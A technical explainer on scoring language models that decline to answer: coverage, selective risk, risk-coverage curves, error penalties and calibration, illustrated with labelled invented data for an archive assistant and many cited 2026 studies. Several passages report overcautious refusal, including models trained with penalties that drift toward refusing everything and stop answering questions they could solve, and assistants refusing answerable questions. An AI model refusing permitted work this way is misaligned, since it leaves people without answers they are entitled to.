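A model's written reason for refusing can be checked without sorting it into fixed categories. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether the refusing model's explanation identifies the same gap in the question as a reference description. In one example, a problem gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A model that refuses and says the problem lies in the equation for x is right to refuse, but its explanation is wrong.

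DeepSeek-V3 refused 58.4% of the unanswerable questions in the test and identified the gap in 85.8% of those refusals. Qwen2.5 7B refused 47.2% but identified the gap in only 4.9% of its refusals. Part of this difference may reflect how the models interpreted the task. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen's refusal rate hardly changed, but it both refused and identified the gap on 36.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 2.3%. The test is also limited because the judge compares each explanation with a single reference. A question may have several gaps, and the judge may reject a valid explanation that the reference omits.

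Liang and colleagues used a similar score to train a small model. For an unanswerable question, a refusal earned 0.3 points and a correct explanation earned another 0.7. Refusing an answerable question lost a point. The trained model refused 20.4% of answerable questions. When trained without the penalty, it refused 36.2%, although it also identified more of the real gaps. A score for explanations should therefore include answerable questions too.

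Suppose the archivist reads the assistant's 36 justified refusals and finds that 27 name the real gap. That is 75% of the justified refusals but 45% of the 60 questions that called for a refusal. Liang and colleagues' weights give 1 point for each of those 27 refusals and 0.3 for each of the other 9, so the assistant earns 29.7 points out of 60, before any deduction for its 20 unjustified refusals.

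The assistant may also give reasons for those 20 refusals, and the archivist can check them. If it says "The transcripts do not give the number of looms" when a transcript does, the reason is false, and a reader who believes it may stop searching. "I found a table but may be misreading it" could be true in the same case, and the reader would learn which document to open. The archivist can test a claim about the documents against her sufficiency labels, and she can test a claim about the assistant's own reading by forcing it to answer.

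## Coverage and the error rate among assertions

The more questions a system refuses, the easier it is to keep wrong answers out of the rest. An error rate among assertions therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how many questions the system answered. Suppose a test has N questions, and the system asserts answers to A of them and gets W of those wrong. Then:

- coverage = A / N
- selective risk = W / A

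The archive assistant has a coverage of 144/200 = 0.72 and a selective risk of 26/144 = 18.1%. It could reach a coverage of 1 by guessing whenever it would otherwise refuse. A system that refuses everything makes no errors, but its selective risk is undefined (0/0). A system that answers one easy question correctly and refuses the other 199 has a selective risk of zero and a coverage of 0.005.

The trade-off is much older than language models. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that may reject an unclear input instead of guessing. The second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives the best rule for rejecting inputs and relates the error rate to the rejection rate, but the rule requires the designer to know the underlying probabilities. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener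 asked what a program can guarantee if it has to learn from examples instead, and named the problem the risk-coverage trade-off. A program can avoid all errors by rejecting everything, so they asked how much it could answer without ever being wrong. Their strategy answers only when every candidate hypothesis that fits the examples gives the same answer. It never errs if one of the candidates is true, but in unfavorable cases it rejects everything.

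### Building a risk-coverage curve

When a system states its confidence, an evaluator can choose a threshold, withhold every answer below it and recalculate coverage and the error rate among assertions. Repeating this for each possible threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. The archive assistant uses only three confidence values, so its curve has three points.

| Lowest confidence accepted (invented data) | Assertions | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
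|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.97 | 80 | 6 | 0.40 | 7.5% |
| 0.85 | 120 | 16 | 0.60 | 13.3% |
| 0.70 | 144 | 26 | 0.72 | 18.1% |

At the strictest threshold, readers see only the 80 most confident assertions. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 adds 40 assertions, 10 of them wrong, and lowering it to 0.70 adds another 24, 10 of them wrong. Although 42% of the assertions added in the last step are wrong, selective risk rises by less than five percentage points because the average includes the 120 earlier assertions, which are more accurate. The best threshold depends on how heavily the archive weighs an error or what cap it sets on the error rate.

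The curve slopes only because the assistant's confidence is related to whether its assertions are correct. If the archive withheld 64 of the 144 assertions at random, coverage would fall to 0.40, but the expected selective risk would stay at 18.1%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared random refusal with confidence-based refusal for models that flag harmful content. At a coverage of 0.50, Qwen2.5-32B had a selective risk of 13.6% when it refused at random and 4.4% when it kept its most confident answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 46.4% and 33.2%.

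Measuring confidence differently can give the same model a very different curve. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B answered multiple-choice science questions. When at most 10% of the accepted answers could be wrong, ranking answers by the model's own check of each one allowed a coverage of 46.3%, compared with 0.9% for ranking them by average likelihood.

The error rate can also rise as coverage falls. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 test items and had them choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all items and on 98.7% of the 30% in which it was most confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy did not change with coverage, because the answers it withdrew were right as often as those it kept. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy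 fell from 85.3% on all items to 11.3% on its most confident tenth. It kept mostly wrong answers and withdrew almost only right ones. The reversal was nearly perfect, so the model may have misread the options rather than misjudged its answers. Either way, a system that used those choices to decide which answers to show would show mostly wrong ones.

### The area under the curve

To compare whole risk-coverage curves, researchers often use the area under the curve, or AURC, where lower is better. They rank all N answers from most to least confident, find the error rate for the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, then average these N rates.

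The archive's curve stops at a coverage of 0.72 because a refusal leaves no answer to rank. To complete it, the archivist can use the earlier estimate that forced answers to the 56 refused questions would be right 24 times and wrong 32 times. If she ranks these answers below all the others, the curve ends at a coverage of 1 with 58 wrong answers out of 200, or 29%. The area under the curve is then about 0.14, so selective risk averages about 14% over all levels of coverage.

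That average includes coverage levels nobody would choose. Below 0.40, which is two fifths of the range, the archive would withhold some of its best answers without making the rest more reliable. The average can also be good even when the result is poor at the coverage a user needs.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to split a scientific claim or question into conditions, then checks each condition against the evidence with an entailment model. The results of those checks determine both the answer and its confidence. The system was tested with six language models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. With all six, selective risk was higher at coverages of 0.90 and 0.80 than with no refusals. The increases were at most 4.5 points and may be due to chance, but they give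 no sign that withholding the least confident tenth or fifth of answers helped. With Flan-T5, for example, 44% of all answers were wrong, and selective risk at a coverage of 0.80 was 46.3%. The area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.389, lower than the overall error rate, so risk must have fallen at lower coverages.

The paper also reports curves for SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where risk did fall at both coverages. But a version of the system that skipped the evidence check and always answered "not enough information" scored 100% on SciFact, while a version that had to support or refute every claim scored zero. Apparently "not enough information" was the correct label for every claim tested, so the curves can't show whether the system distinguishes true claims from false ones.

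The area also depends on how accurate the system is before it refuses anything. With 58 wrong answers out of 200, the archive assistant would have an area of 0.29 if its confidence were random and about 0.05 if every right answer ranked above every wrong one. A more accurate system could have a smaller area even with less informative confidence. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a proposal to rescale the area between these two limits. On that scale, the assistant achieves about 62% of the possible improvement over a random ranking.

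Rescaling leaves another problem, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) set out to correct in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. An error near the top of the ranking counts in almost every rate in the average, and it greatly raises the early ones. In a ranking of 200 answers, an error in first place adds over eight times as much to the area as one in 100th place.

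This imbalance can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found a method that was more accurate than a rival and ranked its answers better, yet had a worse area. The worse area came from a few of the method's 446 errors, which were among its most confident. Those photographs were ambiguous or mislabeled, so faults in the labels may have decided the result.

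Their alternative divides wrong assertions by all questions instead of by assertions. They call this ratio, W/N, the generalized risk, and the area under its curve is the AUGRC. An error ranked first then counts only about twice as much as one ranked 100th. For the archive, generalized risk is 3%, 8%, 13% and 29% at coverages of 0.40, 0.60, 0.72 and 1, and the AUGRC is 0.088. This means that if the archive's coverage were set at random, an average of 8.8% of all questions would get a wrong assertion.

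The AUGRC can also be calculated from two familiar quantities. Let a be accuracy when the system answers everything. Let AUROC be the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Then:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

For the archive assistant, a is 0.71 and AUROC is 0.775, so the two terms are 0.046 and 0.042. Better ranking could eliminate the first term, but the second would shrink only if the assistant made fewer mistakes. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence measures on six image datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three measures on five of the datasets.

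AUGRC still averages over coverages that nobody would use, although an evaluator can restrict it to a relevant range. It also adds nothing to AUROC when two confidence measures rank the same answers, because accuracy is then identical and the measure with the higher AUROC always has the better AUGRC (*One Score, Two Decisions*, 2026). Neither area reflects how serious the errors are. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk-coverage curve even if one makes more serious mistakes.

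### Systems that give one point

Developers can also train a model to produce refusals directly. When such a model refuses, it gives no answer that could be scored, and it has no threshold to adjust, so a test yields one coverage and one selective risk. An evaluator can withhold more of the model's answers with a confidence filter, but this traces only the part of the risk-coverage curve below the model's own coverage.

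Retraining the model with different refusal rewards may add few distinct operating points. Zhang and colleagues tried this with TruthRL, a training method that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for a refusal. When a refusal also earned −1, the models answered almost everything. Raising the refusal reward to −0.9 sharply reduced coverage, but further increases had little or no consistent effect. With refusal rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

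A fair comparison therefore requires matched coverage. The evaluator counts how many questions the trained model answers, keeps the same number of the other system's most confident answers, and compares the two error rates. Suppose a second assistant answers 100 of the archive's 200 questions and gets nine wrong. Its selective risk is 9%, compared with 18.1% for the first assistant. To match its coverage, the archivist keeps the first assistant's 80 most confident assertions and draws 20 at random from the 40 with a confidence of 0.85. She can expect 11 errors, six among the 80 and five among the 20. The gap shrinks from nine points to two, which could easily be due to chance.

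Zhang and colleagues used this method to test whether training a model to refuse makes it better at choosing which questions to answer. They used three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, which the models answered without documents. They trained one copy of each model with TruthRL, then withheld the original model's least confident answers until its coverage matched the trained copy's. Their best confidence measure for this comparison was semantic entropy, which involves sampling ten more answers and checking how closely they agree in meaning.

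TruthRL had the lower average selective risk, 26.9% against 31.3%. Training can produce such a difference by turning wrong answers into right ones or by making the model better at withholding answers that would have been wrong. The researchers separated these effects by tracking what happened to each of the original model's answers. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, calculated from their percentages.

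| Per 1,000 questions | Original model with semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model's wrong answers | 398 | 398 |
| Net reduction from better answers | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 237 | 235 |
| Wrong answers remaining | 161 | 118 |
| Questions answered | 727 | 727 |
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL's whole advantage here came from better answers. Across all nine combinations, 84.3% of its refusals were on questions the original model had answered wrongly, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. A cruder confidence measure, the average probability of the answer's words, reached 59.5%, so comparing TruthRL only with that measure would have made it seem better at choosing what to refuse.

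In one comparison, *MuninAI* (2026) reports that adding its research software to a model reduced coverage from 0.844 to 0.628 and selective risk from 51.8% to 10.4%. The share of all questions answered correctly therefore rose from 41% to 56%. Withholding answers cannot increase the number of correct ones, so the software must also have improved the answers.

Zhang and colleagues then trained their models only to answer correctly, and had them refuse when confidence fell below a threshold. A small classifier estimated confidence by predicting from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. At matched coverage, this method had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk averaged 1.5 points lower across all 27. Most of that average comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, where risk was about five points lower, while on the other two models it was 0.3 points higher.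 The 27 comparisons also overlap, since they include three versions of TruthRL with nearly the same coverage. The results suggest that the simpler method is about as good as TruthRL, and it lets the user adjust coverage without retraining. This has not been tested on larger models or on assistants that answer from documents.

### When the mix of questions changes

Matched coverage is fair only if both systems face the same questions. The archive assistant answers 120 of the 140 questions that its documents can settle and gets 10% of those answers wrong. Of the other 60 questions, it answers 24 and gets 58% wrong. If it behaved in exactly the same way on tests with different proportions of the two kinds, its results would be:

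| Questions the documents can settle (invented data) | Other questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 180 | 20 | 0.81 | 12% |
| 140 | 60 | 0.72 | 18% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.63 | 25% |

An easier test raises coverage and lowers selective risk, whereas lowering the confidence threshold usually raises both. If an archive manager sees coverage rise and risk fall from one year to the next, the assistant may have improved, or readers may have asked easier questions. Running both years' versions on the same questions would show whether the assistant had improved.

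The language of a request can have a similar effect. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent three commercial models the same 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted, and the researchers accepted only answers with confidence of at least 0.9. Coverage for OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Its selective risk was 5.1% in English and 8.1% in Javanese. If a service went from English requests alone to an equal mix of English and Javanese, its coverage would fall to 43% and its selective risk would rise to about 6%.

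Coverage still differed between languages when Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each one to allow 5% selective risk. On new requests, gpt-6-luna's coverage was 57.8% in English and averaged 40.5% in the other languages. The languages therefore have different risk-coverage curves, which a single curve for all users would hide.

Mixing different kinds of question can also make confidence less useful for ranking answers. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested an early language model on questions like those in its training data and on unfamiliar ones. When its confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on the familiar questions but only 45% of the time on the unfamiliar ones. A single threshold therefore lets through too many errors on unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues trained a separate program on both kinds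 of question to predict whether each answer was right. On mixed tests, it raised the coverage possible at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56%. When the test contained only one kind of question, it had almost no advantage over the model's own confidence.

Evaluators can check for this problem by ranking each kind of question separately. *Safety-Flag* ranked all its test items together, and also ranked each dataset separately and averaged the results. For four of its models, selective risk at a coverage of 0.50 differed by no more than 1.3 points between the two methods, so those models' confidence did more than separate easy datasets from hard ones.

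## Setting a price on wrong assertions

A risk-coverage curve shows which combinations of coverage and error rate a system can reach, but not which one to choose. One way to choose is to penalize errors. A correct assertion earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong assertion loses L points, where L is the *error penalty*. If L is 3, one wrong assertion cancels three correct ones.

### From a penalty to a confidence threshold

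Suppose a system has a candidate answer that is correct with probability p. If it asserts the answer, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

If it refuses, its score is 0. Asserting is therefore better when p − L(1 − p) is positive, which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold* t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. The penalty that matches a given threshold is L = t / (1 − t). The rule is a simple case of Chow's 1970 rule for rejecting unclear inputs.

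Ordinary accuracy is the case L = 0, where the threshold is also 0 and any guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is worthwhile on every test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Exams have long used small penalties to discourage blind guessing. If a four-option exam deducts a third of a point for each error, the threshold is 0.25, and a candidate who picks at random gains nothing on average. AA-Omniscience's net score is the case L = 1.

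### Scoring the archive assistant

The archive assistant gave 118 correct answers and 26 wrong ones to 200 questions, so its average score is (118 − 26L) / 200. The next table gives this score at four values of the penalty L, along with the scores the assistant would get if the archive showed readers only the assistant's more confident assertions.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | All 144 assertions (invented data) | 120 most confident | 80 most confident |
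|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

A program that refuses every question scores 0 at any penalty. If the archive shows all 144 assertions, the assistant beats that program until L reaches 118/26, or about 4.5. The matching threshold is 118/144, or 0.82, which is also the share of its assertions that are correct. This is no coincidence, because the average score can be written as

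coverage × (share of assertions correct − t) / (1 − t)

A system therefore scores higher than constant refusal only when its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t. At a given accuracy, higher coverage increases the size of the gain or loss but doesn't change its sign.

A positive total can still include assertions that lose points. At L = 3, where the threshold is 75%, the 24 least confident assertions lose the assistant 16 points because only 58% of them are correct. The 40 assertions with a confidence of 0.85 are correct exactly 75% of the time, so showing or withholding them doesn't change the total. At L = 9, only the 80 most confident assertions are worth showing.

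Some papers apply the same rule on other scales. One version gives t points for a refusal and none for an error, and another gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for a refusal. At a threshold of 0.75, the assistant's 0.20 becomes 0.80 on the first scale and 0.05 on the second. Systems rank in the same order at a given threshold, but 0.80 looks much better than it is, since a system that always refused would score 0.75 on that scale.

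### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy-based tests favor models that guess, because developers choose training data and methods partly by benchmark scores. They doubt that more hallucination tests would change this while the best-known tests still count a refusal as an error. They propose keeping the existing questions and adding the scoring rule to each one, which they call an open rubric. The rule might be that each error loses 3 points, or that a refusal gets 75% credit and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The model can then use the rule to decide whether to guess or refuse.

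To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues asked whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, then checks whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it submits the first, and otherwise it refuses. The team ran this check in February 2026 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using every SimpleQA question. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then the score with it.

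| Model | L = 0, not stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy. The two columns without a stated penalty show how the check changes the answers, because the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 went from 49 right and 44 wrong to 42 right and 14 wrong. It lost 7 correct answers and avoided 30 errors, so the check is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of a point. The break-even penalty is highest for Gemini, at roughly half a point.

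Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. The gains at a stated penalty of 0 are weaker evidence of the check's effect, because there Kalai and colleagues replaced it with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers and never refuses. That prompt improved scores by only one or two points per 100 questions.

At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, even though the prompt had given them those thresholds. The check raised their scores at both penalties, and it can make a model worth consulting when it otherwise would not be. When the prompt gave no penalty, Gemini with the check got about 61 of every 100 questions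 right and 9 wrong, which would earn it 0.34 at L = 3. Without the check, it would earn −0.13.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that omits it is closer to normal use. An open rubric measures how well a model follows a stated penalty, and models may do this badly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models refused about equally often whether the stated threshold was 0.5 or 0.9. A test without a stated penalty could instead measure whether a model recognizes how serious an error would be, but the evaluator would need a defensible penalty for each question.

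### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer who knows the penalty can train a model on the penalized score or leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on short factual questions without documents. They used the scale that gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one.

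For the training approach, the researchers compared four versions of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For the filtering approach, they trained a selector, a separately tuned copy of the same model that estimates how likely a proposed answer to a question is to be right. They trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, and adjusted its estimates using another 500 questions. They then showed an answer only if the estimate was above t. As a baseline that needed no trained selector, they filtered answers by the original model's own estimate of whether each was true, adjusted in the same way.

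The results below are averages over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7. Coverage and errors are for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The last column gives scores on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Method | Coverage | Wrong, as share of assertions | Score on TriviaQA | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Threshold stated in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
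| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% | −0.027 to 0.009 | −0.077 to −0.023 |
| Filter using the model's own judgment | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Filter using the trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Constant refusal | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let the system answer more questions with fewer errors on average, but almost all of the added coverage came from the 0.85 threshold. There, the baseline showed only two of its 2,000 answers, while the selector showed 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong. At the 0.65 threshold, both filters showed answers to about 40% of the questions, and the selector reduced the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2%.

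The scores look tiny partly because a perfect system would average only 0.25 on this scale. With 1 point for a correct answer, the selector scored 0.22 at the lower threshold and 0.05 at the higher one, while the baseline scored 0.14 and 0.001.

Terven and colleagues found no reliable difference between the versions of reinforcement learning, because the direction of the difference changed when they repeated the training from different random starting points. The penalty can disappear from the training signal because the method rewards a response for scoring above its group's average. If every response to a question is an assertion, the scale subtracts t from all the scores, so t cancels out of the comparison. The model therefore learns about the penalty only from groups that mix assertions and refusals. The experiment does not show that filtering is generally better than training, since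 the two approaches used different amounts of data and computing time.

According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a model trained with a penalty for wrong answers may drift toward refusing everything if answering everything loses it points. Its average score then rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress. In the paper's experiments, within ten training updates, models stopped answering questions they could still solve. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty produces only one balance between coverage and accuracy, so a user with a different penalty generally needs another model.

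The selector did better than the baseline on NQ-Open but worse than refusing every question. At the threshold of 0.65, only 54% of the answers it showed were right. Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted the selector on TriviaQA and did not readjust it for NQ-Open, so its estimates may have been too high there.

Grading errors account for some of the shortfall. The program marked answers by exact match, and a human review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting the reviewed responses raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, with a plausible range from −0.015 to 0.006. The true score could therefore be slightly above zero, particularly as most responses were not reviewed. Grading errors matter more as the penalty rises, because a correct answer marked wrong loses the point it should have earned and a further L points.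 At L = 9, one such error would lower the archive assistant's average score by 0.05.

### Ranking models across thresholds

A ranking at one penalty may not hold at another. The archive's matched-coverage example included a more cautious assistant that answers 100 questions and gets nine wrong. At L = 1, it scores 0.41, below the original assistant's 0.46. At L = 3, it scores 0.32, above the original's 0.20. Their scores are equal at L = 27/17, or about 1.6, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.61.

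In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards publish rankings over a range of thresholds, so that developers can use the one that matches how serious errors are in their own application. A single range is enough because the ranking depends only on the threshold t. This holds for any points an evaluator gives for correct answers, refusals and errors, provided that a correct answer receives the most and an error no more than a refusal. A table of these rankings would also show the threshold at which each model stops doing better than refusing every question.

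Ravikumar illustrates this with published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview ranks first at L = 1 and fifth at L = 2. Claude 3 Sonnet rises from fourth to first, even though about 77% of its answers were wrong, because it answered only a quarter of the questions and so had fewer chances to lose points. All eight models score below zero at both penalties, so the top-ranked model is merely the one that loses the fewest points, and a user who faces those penalties would do better to consult none of them.

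Changing L can also reverse the ranking of much newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 had the same net score on AA-Omniscience's original questions, with L set at 1. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so it leads when L is below 1 and trails when it is above 1. At L = 3, both models score just below zero.

Rescoring old answers this way treats each model's behavior as fixed. A model that knew the penalty might refuse more often, which is what an open rubric tests. But fixed behavior is the right thing to measure when a product gives its users no way to set a penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial systems that answer from documents, without telling them about the scoring, which used L = 4. The three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the systems.

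| System | Correct | Refused | Score at L = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI has the highest score at every penalty L tested from 1 to 9. Only part of OpenAI's lead comes from the penalty for wrong answers. Do Rosario and colleagues also deducted 4 points for each correct answer to the 18 questions that the documents could not answer, and Gemini answered nearly all of them. Without this deduction, the scores at L = 4 would be about 0.87 for OpenAI and 0.85 for Gemini, and OpenAI would overtake Gemini only when L was nearly 2.

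*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) combines all thresholds into a single number by averaging the penalized score over every t from 0 to 1. It assumes that the system states a confidence s and asserts whenever t is at most s. The average is then s for a correct answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. For the archive assistant, an error stated with a confidence of 0.70 loses 0.50 points, and one stated with 0.97 loses 2.54. The assistant's average score over the 200 questions is 0.38 if refusals count as zero. All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested had negative averages on SimpleQA.

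Averaging evenly across thresholds is still a choice about how heavily to penalize wrong assertions. It gives half of the weight to penalties below 1 and a tenth to penalties above 9, which may be more suitable for a trivia game than for a pharmacy. Wu and colleagues let the evaluator weight the thresholds differently, but someone then has to choose the weights.

### Who should set the penalty

The penalty L cannot be derived from the score, because it depends on what happens after the system answers. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, placing a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive L is consistent with this ranking. Ravikumar leaves the threshold to the leaderboard's designer, but argues that no single value suits creative writing, medicine and law.

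The people who bear the consequences of errors are better placed to set the penalty for a particular use. They can estimate it by comparing each outcome with a refusal. Suppose that when the archive assistant refuses, a reader needs 20 minutes to find the answer in the original papers. A correct answer saves those 20 minutes. A wrong answer wastes an hour, and the reader still has to search the papers afterward. An error then wastes three times as much time as a correct answer saves, so L is 3. L would be higher for a genealogist who would print the wrong date in a book.

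These estimates are rough, but a range may be enough for a decision. To choose between the archive's two assistants when each shows all its assertions, the manager only has to know whether L is above or below 1.6. If readers differ widely, the archive can let each reader choose a threshold and filter the answers accordingly.

A developer or vendor that sets the penalty L after seeing the results can choose a value that favors its own system. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing L before the test or by publishing scores over a range of values, as Do Rosario and colleagues did.

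The cost of a refusal also varies. A refusal does little harm if an archivist is at the next desk, but it may leave a reader at home with no answer at all. *UtilityBench* therefore adds a charge C for refusing a question that has enough information for an answer. For such a question, asserting is better when p − L(1 − p) is greater than −C, so the threshold becomes

t = (L − C) / (1 + L)

At L = 3, raising C from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.50. If C is at least L, the system should always answer. The formula assumes that the question is answerable, but the system may not know this when it decides whether to answer.

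### Errors of unequal harm

With a single penalty, every error counts the same. Suppose instead that some of the questions the archive receives are about the boundaries of a property now in dispute, and that an error on one of these loses 20 points, while an error on any other question loses 1. If two of the assistant's 26 errors concern boundaries, its average score is (118 − 24 − 40) / 200, or 0.27. If five do, the score is just below zero. With these penalties, the assistant should answer a boundary question only if it is more than 95% likely to be right, but for other questions 50% is enough.

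Assigning such penalties by hand is slow, so *UtilityBench* used language models to estimate them for 15,000 questions. The models compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would have the greatest and the least consequences. A statistical model combined these choices into a penalty for each question. To check the result, 25 people made the same kind of choice for 1,500 of the questions. The correlation between the human and model rankings was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports the broad order of the questions, but it is little evidence of whether one error is five or fifty times as harmful as another, and the thresholds depend on those ratios.

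Half of the questions in *UtilityBench* call for a refusal, and a justified refusal scores as much as a correct answer, so it is hard to tell how much the unequal penalties affect a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the higher overall score because it refused 92% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the benchmark kept its usual penalty of 2 for a needless refusal but penalized all errors equally, Gemini would still have the higher average score as long as the penalty for an error was above about 0.7.

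The penalty for needless refusals also affects the ranking of the 20 tested models. Their order changed little with penalties between 0.5 and 4, shifted noticeably at 8, and changed substantially from 16 onward, as models that attempted more questions moved up.

Even setting a separate penalty for each question is a simplification, because two wrong answers to the same question can do different amounts of harm. For example, placing a disputed boundary a foot from its true line may matter much less than placing it on the wrong side of a house.

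A model that could judge the stakes itself might not need assigned penalties. *UtilityBench* tested this by instructing four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. With this instruction, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.75 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1, slightly better than the 0.73 it scored with a simple reminder that it could refuse. The other three models did better with the reminder, and two of them scored hardly better with the risk instruction than with no extra instruction.

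## Calibration of stated confidence and of the decision to answer

The rule of asserting only when a system's estimated chance of being right is above the threshold t works only if that estimate is accurate. Some systems state the estimate, so an evaluator can compare it with the results. Others only answer or refuse, so the evaluator has to infer from their decisions how much risk of error they accept.

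### Comparing stated confidence with results

One answer can't show whether a confidence of 0.85 was appropriate, because the answer is either right or wrong. The evaluator therefore groups answers by stated confidence and calculates the fraction of answers in each group that are right.

| Stated confidence (invented data) | Assertions | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.97 | 80 | 92.5% | 4.5 points |
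| 0.85 | 40 | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| 0.70 | 24 | 58.3% | 11.7 points |

The archive assistant is overconfident in all three groups. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of answers:

(80 × 0.045 + 40 × 0.100 + 24 × 0.117) / 144 = 0.072

A gap of this size can change a decision. If the error penalty L is 4, the threshold is 0.80, so an archive that trusted the stated figures would show the 40 assertions with a stated confidence of 0.85. Only 30 of them are right, so showing them would lose 10 points.

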